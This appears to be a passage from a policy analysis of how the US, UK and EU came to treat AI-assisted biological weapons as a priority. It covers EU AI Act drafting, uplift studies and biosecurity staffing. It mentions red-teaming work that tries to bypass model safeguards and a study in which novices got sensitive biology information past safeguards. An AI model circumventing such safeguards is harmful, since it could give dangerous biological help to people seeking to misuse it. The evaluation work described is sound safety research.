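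### The trigger, the choice of biology and the speed

The arrival of ChatGPT and GPT-4 was the trigger in both capitals, and of the conclusions here this one deserves the most confidence. The specialists' warnings and the biodefence offices both predated the models, but neither had led to a policy on AI and biology. In May 2023, within six months of ChatGPT's release, the US president and the British prime minister each called in the heads of the leading labs. In one sense this favours the labs' explanation, but the politicians were reacting first to the companies' products, and the published accounts of the meetings don't mention biology.

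Why the two governments chose biology is less certain. In Washington, the July list fits the labs' explanation best, because it follows the tests that the labs and their outside evaluators had been running. Matheny had made a similar case in Congress four months earlier, and he may have prepared officials to accept it. Britain chose biology later, or at least announced the choice later, after the White House had shown it the American commitments and while Britain was hiring some of the same experts. There is little evidence in either capital that Covid influenced the choice. If TIME is right, the comparison with pandemics caught Sunak's attention, but it could have made him worry about extinction in general rather than biology in particular.

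Existing institutions mattered most for speed. Biden signed his order 101 days after the July commitments. His officials could move that fast because they had an old law on industrial mobilisation, established agencies to assign work to, a policy on DNA orders that already needed updating and, probably, draft text from RAND. None of this required Congress to act, and Congress passed none of the many similar proposals before it.

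Sunak had fewer biodefence scientists to call on, but he could set up a unit under his own authority and ask the chief executives of three labs in person for access. He announced their agreement 19 days later. He could do this quickly because the arrangement was voluntary, which also meant the labs decided how much access to give.

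## Why the EU came later and gave biology less emphasis

Within 19 days, Rishi Sunak got three companies to promise access to their models, but they could have withdrawn the promise. The EU took more than three years to pass its AI Act, and any company that offers a very large model in Europe has to comply with it. Yet the Act names biological weapons only in a recital, not in its articles. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs in which EU legislators give their reasons for a law. An explanation that works for the US and the UK should also account for why the EU took up the subject later and gave it less emphasis.

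### A law about products and rights

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it classified AI by its intended use. It wanted to ban a few uses, strictly regulate "high-risk" ones such as recruitment, and require openness about some others. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a legal analysis of the negotiations, reports that the Commission estimated 5% to 15% of applications would be high-risk. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* describes the Act as product-safety legislation. The seller of a finished system had to show that it was safe for its purpose, while a firm that had only trained the underlying model had to do little more than cooperate. This scheme had no obvious place for dangers that come from the knowledge a model contains, regardless of the seller's intended use.

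The limits on the EU's powers had a similar effect. The EU can legislate only where its treaties allow, and they leave national security to the member states. The AI Act opens by citing two treaty articles, one on personal data and one on the single market, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *EU AI Act & UK AI Principles Navigator*.

But this was not an absolute obstacle. The EU already restricts the sale of chemicals that people can turn into home-made explosives, and it passed that law under its single-market powers too. The Commission could have dealt with AI and weapons the same way in 2021 if its officials had thought the danger was urgent.

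### General-purpose models enter the text

Member states first had to decide whether the Act should cover general-purpose AI. They negotiate in the Council of the EU, whose presidency rotates every six months. The Slovenian presidency proposed excluding general-purpose AI. The French and then the Czech presidencies included it, but only where somebody might put it to a high-risk use. The Council agreed its position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Under that text, a developer could have avoided the new duties by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms of service.

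The European Parliament was working more slowly, so its members had time to react. In June 2023 they added the term "foundation model" to the legal text for the first time, as Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) notes, and proposed duties for such models regardless of their use. Developers would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. The list did not include weapons, although three months earlier OpenAI had published its tests of whether GPT-4 could help with them.

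That autumn, negotiations between the Council, Parliament and Commission nearly broke down over these models. Germany and France, with Italy's support, wanted to spare their own AI companies, according to *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk* (Kohn and van Neerven, 2023). They preferred codes of conduct to legal rules. The dispute was about burdens on business, and neither side needed to take a position on biological risk.

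Spain, which then held the presidency, circulated a compromise on 28 November. Its text, in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), introduced the idea of systemic risk, which the Spanish officials defined as serious harm to the economy or society arising from the abilities of the most advanced models. They gave public health, national security and public policy as examples of what might suffer, and did not mention weapons or fundamental rights in the definition. They also wanted developers of the largest models to help write codes of practice that took account of "international approaches".

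The negotiators settled the rules on general-purpose models during a 22-hour session that began on 6 December, Agence Europe reported. A compromise text that leaked the next day contained a recital about AI lowering the barriers to developing weapons, and the definition of systemic risk now covered fundamental rights as well. The weapons wording therefore entered the main negotiating text within about nine days of Spain's November draft. That draft had left gaps for recitals, however, so this one may already have existed.

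### Where the wording came from

The final version is in the European Commission's *Recital 110*, which begins with general effects, such as major accidents and harm to democratic processes. It then lists what "international approaches have so far identified". The legislators copied most of this list from those approaches.

The recital's CBRN wording closely follows the G7 code from October 2023. Both describe lower barriers to "weapons development, design acquisition, or use", and both lack the comma that belongs after "design". The recital's next items, from cyberattack to a chain reaction that could affect "an entire city", also come from the code, in the same order. Its opening item, on misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", repeats the Bletchley Declaration, issued the same week as the code. The legislators dropped the G7's reference to non-state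 actors and its remark that cyber capabilities can be useful for defence.

Two groups of drafters are very unlikely to have made the same punctuation mistake independently. This is the clearest pass of a smoking-gun test in the record, and it favours the summit diplomacy explanation. The shared wording in Brussels came from joint texts, as that explanation predicts, whereas in Washington it had appeared in domestic texts first.

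It is less clear who did the copying. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* reports that the Commission guided the deal but that its contribution is not public. The Commission is a plausible source, since it helps represent the EU at the G7 and published the code on its website the day the leaders adopted it. But Germany, France and Italy are also G7 members, and wording they had approved five weeks earlier would have been convenient for everyone in a negotiation that ran through the night.

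The recital is also limited evidence of European concern about biology, because the legislators copied nearly the whole G7 list and would have included CBRN even if none of them had strong views on biology. The G7 had taken much of its list from the commitments that companies made to the White House in July 2023, and those commitments resembled what the leading labs were already testing for. The labs' categories thus reached European law through the White House commitments and the G7 list, without any company having to argue for them in Brussels.

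### From six risks to four

A recital is not binding on its own, but courts and regulators use recitals to interpret a law's articles. The Act's drafters left the details to a Code of Practice, which the Commission's new AI Office organised. Biology became more prominent in the Code, while fundamental rights became less so.

| Text | Weapons | Fundamental rights |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's proposal, April 2021 | Not mentioned | A central aim |
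| Parliament's position, June 2023 | Not among the listed risks | A listed risk for foundation models |
| Spanish draft, 28 November 2023 | Not mentioned | Not in the definition of systemic risk |
| Leaked deal, 7 December 2023 | In a recital | In the definition |
| AI Act, June 2024 | CBRN, in a recital | Discrimination, in the same recital |
| Code, first draft, November 2024 | CBRN, one of six systemic risks | Large-scale discrimination, one of the six |
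| Code, final text, July 2025 | CBRN, one of four risks to assess every time | Part of a wider search for other risks |

DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft of the General-Purpose AI Code* lists the first draft's other four risks as cyberattack, loss of control, the use of models to automate AI research, and persuasion and manipulation. The four compulsory risks in the final text are CBRN, loss of control, cyberattack and harmful manipulation. Companies must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights, according to CSET (2025).

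In practice, a company that follows the Code has to work through scenarios for a CBRN attack, test its model against them and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. It has to do the same for discrimination only if it first decides that its model poses a systemic risk of that kind.

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists alignment with EU values, including the Charter of Fundamental Rights, as its first principle, so the drafters did not openly downgrade rights. Agreement with the Act and with "international approaches" comes second, and the drafters gave metrics from AI safety institutes as an example.

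They had a defensible legal reason for separating discrimination from help with weapons. Under the Act, a systemic risk must be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models. Discrimination fits this definition badly because even a small, old model can reject job applicants unfairly. The Act's high-risk rules also already cover AI in recruitment. Help with weapons seems more likely to grow with a model's ability.

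*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* pointed out a weakness in this reading before the Code existed. Most of the dangers OpenAI reported for GPT-4 had also appeared in its smaller predecessors, so a strict interpretation would exclude much more than discrimination. The recital also explicitly mentions bias and discrimination. The definition therefore allowed the drafters to choose these four risks but did not require them to.

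### Who held the pen

Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs wrote the Code. The AI Office selected them for their expertise and required them to have no financial interest in the outcome. Nine worked on systemic risk, and several came from the circle that had advised the British and American governments. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the international scientific report, led the group on technical safeguards. One of his vice-chairs, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had helped set up Britain's AI Safety Institute while he was a government adviser. Markus Anderljung, a vice-chair of the governance group, works at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which Open Philanthropy has funded. He was the lead author of a July 2023 paper that proposed regulating models above a threshold of computing power, and his co-authors included staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

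The network explanation therefore passes its hoop test easily, since people from the network did some of the drafting. But CBRN was in the Act before the AI Office appointed any of them. They also worked with people who had a different outlook, such as Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament known for criticising technology companies. The drafters received advice from elsewhere too, with 354 responses to the first draft and 336 to the second. They could have made CBRN less important but did not, which is better evidence that they agreed with its inclusion than that they initiated it.

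The four compulsory risks may equally well have come from the labs' published policies. They correspond closely to the four that OpenAI tracked in its first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023: cyberattack, CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI's four did not include discrimination, which the drafters moved out of the compulsory group. The drafters acknowledged drawing on "industry best practice" and on the experience of companies, with which they held separate workshops.

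However, the Code's drafters did not simply copy OpenAI, which stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025, three months before the Code made assessing manipulation compulsory. The Code also requires new work from many companies. CSET cites an assessment in which fewer than half of the companies reviewed reported substantial tests for dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism.

To choose between the network and the labs as explanations, we would need to match the comments on each draft to the changes that followed. A proposal by a company, a member state or a member of the network to make discrimination an optional risk would be stronger evidence than the drafters' careers.

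### A duty without much attention

No single European text both names CBRN risks and binds companies. The Act's article on the largest models requires developers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", but does not list those risks. The recital names CBRN but has no legal force of its own. The Code describes the tests in detail, but companies choose whether to sign it.

Together they still create a legal duty. Since August 2025 the article has applied to models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. A developer that rejects the Code, as Meta announced it would, has to satisfy the Commission in some other way. It would struggle to argue that CBRN is not a systemic risk, because the legislators wrote that it could be one. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral expressed support for the Code.

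The duty has gaps. Companies set their own level of acceptable risk, although they must do so before they know a model's results. They only have to publish summaries of their assessments in limited circumstances. Specialised design tools mostly fall outside the rules, which cover models that can do a wide range of tasks. Biden's order had a lower threshold for models trained on biological data, but the EU has no equivalent. This fits a law whose list of dangers came from companies that make chatbots.

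Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, test a model through remote access, and require a company to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An amending law of July 2026, the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gave the AI Office further powers. It also postponed the high-risk rules, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the legislators' reasons. As a result, the rules on recruitment and similar uses, the core of the 2021 proposal, apply later than the duty on systemic risks, which negotiators added at the end of 2023.

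The UK has nothing comparable, and in July 2026 its government was still promising to consider options for a law. British ministers speak about AI-assisted biological threats far more often than European commissioners do, and British government testers started work sooner, but the testers depend on the companies' consent. The US federal reporting duty lasted less than fifteen months because Biden had created it by executive order, which Trump could revoke himself.

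The EU looks weaker than Britain when measured by money. In May 2025 the AI Office invited bids for technical help with systemic risks, worth €9 million in total, as MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) reported. Britain had started its taskforce with £100 million. Five of the AI Office's six contracts dealt with particular risks, according to a copy of the tender notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The first four matched the compulsory risks in the Code. The fifth, on "sociotechnical risks", went to Technopolis Group, a consultancy that had also helped the AI Office prepare the Code. The AI Office thus kept paying for work on AI's wider effects on society after the drafters had stopped treating discrimination as one of the main systemic risks.

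FAR.AI, a non-profit that studies AI safety, announced in February 2026 that it would lead the work under the three-year CBRN contract (FAR.AI, 2026, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*). Its main partners are SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which models risks from AI. GovAI is among the subcontractors. The consortium will draw up scenarios and danger thresholds with the AI Office, build tests that only the Commission can use, and try to bypass the safeguards on leading models.

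SecureBio had already won a contract for biological tests from CAISI, the American institute (SecureBio 2026). The same evaluators therefore serve both governments, so if the US and EU later reach the same view of a model, their conclusions will not be independent. The EU contract came six months after the duty began, so it cannot explain why the EU adopted the duty. But it shows how the duty creates paid work for specialists, who then have a reason to keep drawing attention to the subject.

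### Whether the law was simply written too early

A simpler explanation for the EU's record is that the Commission drafted its law before anyone in government was worried about AI and biology. In 2023, officials in Washington and London had almost no existing text to work from, while EU officials had a draft of well over a hundred pages that focused on other harms. Two sets of legislators had to agree to every change to that draft.

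If this explanation is right, biology should have entered where the text was still open and easiest to change, and it should be more prominent in texts that officials began later. The weapons wording fits the first two predictions. Negotiators added it in the last days of the negotiations and put it in a recital, where it changed nobody's obligations and so needed little bargaining. The Code fits the third, since its drafters started in 2024 and made it compulsory to address CBRN risks.

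Timing explains Parliament's position of June 2023 less well. Its members were amending the text and writing new rules for exactly these models, yet they left weapons out. They voted five weeks before the White House published the companies' commitments, so they did not yet have an official list to borrow from. But Jason Matheny of RAND had already warned Congress about the danger, and OpenAI's tests were public. The members used the opportunity to address the concerns they already had.

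A better test is a law that the Commission began after the concern arose. The *European Biotech Act* (2025), which the European Commission proposed in December 2025, is mainly about helping European biotechnology firms to grow. Its opening argument covers investment, clinical trials and skills, presents AI chiefly as an opportunity, and gives biosecurity a few sentences. The Commission warned that wider access to biotechnology makes misuse easier, and complained that uneven national rules on screening synthetic DNA raise costs, disadvantage some competitors and "weaken prevention". Even here, officials justified a safeguard against weapons partly as a way to keep competition fair, which a single-market law encourages them to do.

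Their proposal is nevertheless stricter than anything in Biden's order. White & Case's *EU Biotech Act* describes compulsory screening and reporting for certain high-risk products and for benchtop machines that make DNA. Biden could only encourage screening and attach conditions to research money. An advisory group on biosecurity would watch for new risks, including those from AI models used in biology. None of this takes effect unless Parliament and the member states agree.

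The Biotech Act suggests that timing explains the EU's lateness better than its modest emphasis on biology. Commission officials were writing a new law and knew about the danger, yet they made reducing it a secondary aim of a law about competitiveness, with AI a small part of that aim. The Commission's powers and its habit of regulating markets seem to explain the modest emphasis better than the date of the first draft does.

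The contrast gives the readiness explanation some support. The AI Office had to hire outsiders to tell it which answers about biology are dangerous, and did not have them in place until 2026. A European biodefence laboratory might have pressed for attention in 2021, or at least shortened the wait for tests. But the taskforce in London also relied on outsiders and had them within months, so part of the delay arose because the EU is slower to set up bodies and spend money.

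Pandemic politics explains little here, because in 2025 the Commission argued for biosecurity on the grounds of wider access to the technology, not memories of Covid. Advocacy groups in Brussels may well have helped secure the article that now contains the CBRN duty, though biology was not their main argument for it.

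## Whether concern followed the evidence or its supporters after 2023

By the end of 2023, President Biden had signed his executive order, Britain had set up an institute to test models, and EU negotiators had agreed a recital on weapons. Nobody had yet published a controlled comparison of what people can do with and without a chatbot. Over the next three years researchers made several, and the White House lost most of its biosecurity staff. If governments were responding to the danger itself, their attention should have changed with the research findings, but if particular offices, advisers or companies were sustaining that attention, it should have faded where they lost influence.

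### What officials could know in 2023

The experiment that got the most attention in 2023 was a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Three small groups of students with no scientific training asked chatbots how someone might start a pandemic. Within an hour the chatbots had suggested four possible pathogens, and the researchers concluded that such systems would make pandemic agents widely accessible. As *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* points out, no group tried the same task using only the internet, so the exercise could not show how much the chatbots added.

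Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) describe in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists how the exercise reached politicians. The journal Science reported it a few weeks after OpenAI published its tests of GPT-4, and many news stories followed. In July, British intelligence experts judged AI to be about as useful as an extremely junior analyst, but by the autumn Rishi Sunak was warning that it could make biological weapons easier to build.

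Officials' alarm therefore rested on expert judgement, a trend across successive models and an exercise without a control group. This counts against the strict version of the baseline account, in which attention follows measured danger. The precautionary version is consistent with this evidence but harder to test, since almost any evidence short of proof that the models are safe would justify concern.

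### The first controlled studies

In January 2024, RAND published the first study with a comparison group, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). Fifteen teams of three people played attackers in four imaginary scenarios. Four teams had only the internet, and the other 11 also had one of two chatbots. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write a plan.

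Eight specialists, four in biology and four in security, scored the plans from 1 to 9 for biological and for operational feasibility. The overall score was the geometric mean of the two (the square root of their product), which makes sense because an attack has to be feasible in both ways. A plan that scored 9 for one and 1 for the other would get 3, whereas an ordinary average would give it 5.

Mouton and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the plans written with and without a chatbot. They concluded that planning an attack was beyond the models of summer 2023, and that the chatbots' troubling answers mostly repeated what was already online.

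However, the comparison group had only four teams, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Differences in skill and approach between teams probably mattered much more than access to a chatbot. RAND also described the result too broadly when it announced that chatbots did not increase the risk of an attack. Walsh (2024) objected that the researchers had tested only the writing of plans.

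OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), published the same month, describes a larger trial with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, access to the model raised the biologists' average score by 0.88 and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, even though the biologists had a special version of the model that did not refuse dangerous questions.

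This study had its own weaknesses. Participants worked alone for at most five hours, the model could not browse the web, and nobody did any laboratory work. With 100 participants, OpenAI could detect only very large effects. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which wrote the tasks and marked the answers, had also taken part in RAND's study and Anthropic's tests, so the three evaluations were less independent than they look.

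These results count against the crudest versions of the network and lab explanations. RAND had received money from Open Philanthropy and had probably supplied text for Biden's order, and OpenAI had been warning about the risk. Both still published findings that weakened the case for alarm.

### Washington carried on

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, an official body that included Senator Todd Young, reached a similar view that month. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* reports that the commission concluded chatbots did not yet significantly increase the risk of a biological weapon.

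Official attention did not fall. Homeland Security finished its report on AI and weapons in April, ministers in Seoul named biological weapons in May, and Biden signed his memorandum on testing in October. *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024) reports that Los Alamos, an Energy Department laboratory, began studying in July how well a newer OpenAI model could help people with standard laboratory tasks.

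A defender of the baseline can say that officials were worried about future models, and that two small studies of old ones gave them a reason to test more. Most of what the American government did in 2024 was testing and assessment. But agencies were also meeting deadlines that Biden had set before either study came out, and those deadlines applied whatever the studies found. The State Department's arms control bureau even sponsored the skeptical article by Lentzos and colleagues, who thought hype about AI was getting in the way of managing the risk.

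*The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, published at the end of the year, reviews four studies of chatbots, including the MIT exercise. It found no clear evidence of significant uplift in the three that compared chatbots with the internet. The reviewers were also sceptical about the risk from design tools, because using them well takes expert skill and training data are scarce and expensive. They concluded that biological harm from AI was "a future risk rather than an immediate threat", but added that dismissing it would be irresponsible. Four of the 13 reviewers worked for Cohere or Mistral, AI companies with an interest in lighter rules, though most came from universities and research institutes.

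They also had a practical objection to Biden's lower threshold for biological models. Whether a model counts as biological depends on the share of biological data in its training, which a developer can easily change. If they are right, the order's most specific biological duty was also among the easiest to avoid.

The International AI Safety Report of January 2025, led by Yoshua Bengio, put more weight on the trend. It found that general-purpose models had improved substantially since May 2024 in tests of weapons expertise, which made large-scale risks from the next models harder to rule out. It also explained that outsiders know little because governments keep much of the evidence about real attackers secret and the most realistic tests are often illegal. Officials may therefore have had better reasons for concern than the public studies suggest, but nobody outside government can check.

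In March 2025, the US National Academies published the study that Biden's order had requested. By then Trump had revoked the order. The Academies found that AI tools could already design toxins and other fairly simple molecules but could not design an entirely new virus, partly for lack of suitable data. Later that year, researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute reported that they had used AI to write hundreds of virus genomes. Sixteen of them worked, according to Coller in *We Aren’t Ready for the New Age of Biological Threats*. The researchers had modelled the genomes on a natural virus that infects only bacteria, so this was well short of designing a new human disease, but the limits the Academies had described were plainly shifting.

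### A trial in a working laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested practical laboratory work, whereas the main public studies before 2026 had tested what people could find out or write down. In summer 2025, the researchers paid 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to work for eight weeks in a laboratory in Massachusetts. The participants attempted five tasks that together represented the work of making a virus. The tasks used a harmless virus, and staff gave no technical help.

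The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had internet access with AI tools blocked. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three central tasks. The gap is too small to be meaningful, since two more successes in the AI group would have reversed it.

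Other measures slightly favoured AI. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, the task most people completed, compared with 55% of the other group. The difference fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of completing the central sequence by about 1.3. The plausible range was 0.7 to 2.35, so AI might have reduced the chance by about 30% or more than doubled it.

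The trial was the largest of its kind but still too small to reliably detect a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people succeeded in either group that they had only a 36% chance of detecting such an effect. They also supplied a laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to find, and they warned against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case. The models have improved since, and no comparable trial of 2026 models seems to have appeared.

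Before the results were known, the researchers asked specialists and skilled forecasters to predict them. On average, those asked expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to succeed. They overestimated both how easy the work was and how much AI would help. This is one trial, but it suggests that experts in 2025 expected novices to be more capable than they were.

The trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI companies, and Sentinel Bio, which makes biosecurity grants. As with the 2024 studies, people close to the labs and the foundations paid for research that could have embarrassed them.

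A second study from the same month looks far more alarming. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on problems they could solve at a computer. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four problem sets with expert scores. About 90% of participants had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

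The two studies are compatible, and *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) calls their combined findings a "nuanced and useful story". In mid-2025, AI could give a novice most of the answers but not the ability to carry out the work. This difference makes it harder to say whether governments followed the evidence. Companies and government institutes use computer tests most because they are quick and cheap. An official who reads those results will see much more danger than one who reads the laboratory trial, and both can claim to be following the evidence.

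### Skills that are hard to write down

Much of the expert scepticism about AI biological risk depends on the importance of tacit knowledge, which is skill that people acquire by practice and find hard to put into words, such as telling at a glance whether cells are healthy. Lentzos and colleagues argue that these skills are a greater obstacle than getting materials, because living organisms behave unpredictably at every stage of a weapon's development and people have to learn by long trial and error. They reason that if biological weapons were easy to make, more states and terrorist groups would have succeeded. An article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs adds that threat assessments tend to exaggerate the danger by looking at a single stage of a weapon's development, an error that led to costly and ineffective biosecurity programmes after the attacks of September 2001.

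Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, reply that critics overrate tacit knowledge. They cite a Norwegian terrorist who carried out complex chemistry to build a bomb, and past efforts to write down in full how scientists make viruses. They then questioned three models from 2024 and judged that the answers would accurately guide a motivated person through producing a live virus. Nobody followed the instructions, so the study doesn't show that a beginner could do the work the models described. The paper also came from RAND, which had published the reassuring study two years earlier, so RAND evidently had no fixed line on the question.

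The laboratory trial partly supports both sides. Most novices failed at the central sequence despite having the best models available, as the sceptics would expect. But more than half of those with only the internet managed to grow cells, a skill specialists had thought required a teacher. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. For some tasks, tacit knowledge may therefore be a lower barrier than the sceptics believe, but for reasons other than AI.

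If the sceptics are right, the danger did not justify governments being so alarmed in 2023, and something else must explain their reaction. One possibility is that biological threats make a compelling story. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* calls the misuse of AI in biotechnology one of the most "evocative" examples of potential harm, and notes considerable debate about its scale.

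### What the White House lost

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's order, ending the companies' duty to report. The Republicans had promised the repeal in their 2024 platform because they said the order held back innovation, so new evidence about biology did not prompt it.

The loss of staff probably mattered more. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* gives the fullest account, based on interviews with former officials. Biden's team of up to 30 people, which had coordinated the agencies dealing with biological hazards, shrank quickly after Trump's return, and at times nobody at the White House worked only on biosecurity. The administration closed the National Security Council's health security unit and removed everyone from the pandemic office, which it revived only when Ebola spread in Africa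 in spring 2026. It also broke up biological threat units at both the Department of Homeland Security and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

A small, changing group filled some of the gap. It included a junior fellow without a security clearance, two CIA employees who knew little about the field, and a part-timer from RAND. The former officials spoke anonymously and may have had grievances, but the White House did not answer questions about the staffing changes.

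This looks like a good test of the readiness and network explanations. If concern depended on that team and its allies, it should have faded from official policy in 2025.

The test is not entirely clean, because Biden's former officials kept arguing the case from outside government. Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall, his homeland security adviser, led a Harvard report published in August 2026. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) includes a chapter on preventing misuse and about 15 pages on bills concerning AI and biosecurity. Steph Guerra, who had worked on biosecurity at the White House science office and then built up the government's capacity to test models at NIST, now works at RAND (RAND, *Biosecurity in the AI Era*, 2026). Advocacy groups also remained active. The Future of Life Institute and the Federation of American Scientists held a meeting of academic,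 industry and government experts in June 2025, and the Federation's *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) sets out the policy options that came from it.

### What the AI Action Plan kept

In July 2025, with the White House team mostly gone, the administration published its AI Action Plan. Most of it concerns faster innovation, data centres and exports, but its last recommendation is to invest in biosecurity. It warns that AI could give malicious people new ways to make pathogens, and proposes three measures. Institutions that receive federal research money would have to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers, with enforcement instead of voluntary promises. DNA suppliers would get a way to share information about suspicious customers. CAISI, the American testing institute, would keep working with other agencies to build tests for national security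 risks.

In the plan, the administration also told officials to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's guidance on AI risk. It kept biological risk as a concern while discarding much of what its predecessor had meant by AI safety.

So biological risk could stay in official policy without a large biodefence staff at the White House. This weakens any version of the readiness explanation that treats such a staff as essential. But other supporters remained. CAISI and its taskforce of agencies survived, and the labs had become more insistent. Anthropic had activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May, and OpenAI gave a model its High rating for biology in July. The same month, OpenAI invited more than 50 government experts to San Francisco to discuss biological defence, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. A government with few specialists of its own has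 to rely more on companies that have them, so the labs' influence may have grown as the White House team shrank.

### The overdue rules on DNA

The Trump administration published its plan but did much less to carry it out. The Biden administration had issued its screening framework in 2024. In his May 2025 order on biological research, Trump told officials to replace it by August. A year after that deadline, The Philadelphia Inquirer found that the replacement had not appeared. A White House official said the administration was strengthening a policy that had been inadequate and technically limited.

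That may be true, but customers and suppliers meanwhile have no replacement for a framework that the president has called into question. Screening is also one of the few safeguards that would help whether the danger comes from chatbots, design tools or neither. In October 2025 Microsoft researchers showed why the rules need updating. They reported that AI had designed digital versions of thousands of toxins that existing screening systems missed, and described how they had patched the gaps. A government following the evidence closely would have treated this as urgent.

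The readiness explanation fits the delay better than it fits the continued statements. Model testing continued where an institute existed to do it. DNA rules need someone to settle differences between science agencies, health officials, security agencies and suppliers, which had been the White House team's job. If the loss of staff caused the delay, offices affect whether a government acts on a risk more than whether it talks about one.

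Trump's May 2025 order also demanded a stricter policy on risky pathogen experiments, which came out in 2026. That policy addressed the fear Republicans had taken from Covid, while the safeguard that originated in Biden's AI policy remained unfinished. Officials may simply have found the pathogen policy easier to write, but the contrast gives some support to the explanation based on pandemic politics.

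Federal biosecurity spending has followed a similar pattern to the DNA rules. The Council on Strategic Risks found that it peaked in 2024 and fell slightly in Trump's first year, and the administration has proposed further cuts. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, have a bill that would require DNA companies to screen orders. Coller wrote in 2026 that it was still before the Senate.

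### Britain drops the word "safety"

When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said it would focus on security risks, such as biological weapons, not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also set up a team with the Home Office on criminal misuse.

British testers had worked on biology since 2023, so for them the change confirmed an existing priority. Ministers may also have wanted to stay aligned with Washington after Vice President Vance's speech at the Paris summit.

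Within six months, Britain told its institute not to work on bias, the EU Code's drafters removed discrimination from the compulsory risks, and the Trump administration told officials to remove diversity from their guidance. All three kept biological weapons on their agendas. No new research in those months had shown that discrimination by AI had become less of a problem. More plausibly, biology stayed because governments with different politics could all accept it. This resembles the argument from summit diplomacy, applied to domestic politics.

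By October 2026 Britain had announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public funding, the same sum with which it launched the AI taskforce in 2023. The lab will be an independent non-profit. Its first tasks will be to detect threats earlier and develop vaccines and treatments faster, according to *Great Britain*, a copy of the government's announcement in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer.

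OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million more, largely in credits for using their own models, and Engadget's *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab* reports that Google DeepMind will contribute research and access to models. The credits probably cost the companies less than their face value, and they encourage British scientists to depend on the companies' products. The AI companies are helping to pay for defences against a danger that their own models may increase, and they have an obvious reason to prefer this to stricter rules on the models. The vaccines would still be useful whatever the source of an outbreak.

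### Why the White House came back to biology

By August 2026 the White House was trying to rebuild what it had lost. OpenAI had briefed it and half a dozen agencies on biological risks. Politico reported a new initiative involving the White House's cybersecurity office and a senior health official. Scientists still disagreed about how serious the danger was and how soon it might arrive. Crystal Grant of the Council on Strategic Risks told The Philadelphia Inquirer that "the ultimate fears are a ways out", which left time to prepare.

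The order of events does not fit the view that officials were simply responding to biological evidence. The only large laboratory trial came out in February and found little uplift. Officials changed their approach that spring because new models had proved good at hacking, and their interest in biology grew afterwards. They seem to have reasoned that if the companies had been right to warn about software, they might be right about biology too.

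That inference has some basis, because the same models had also been getting better at biological research, and the February trial had tested their predecessors. But software can attack a computer directly, whereas a biological design does nothing until somebody makes it, and most novices in the trial got stuck at that step. Companies are trying to automate laboratories, which could make that step easier, so officials might be right to act before another trial confirms the danger.

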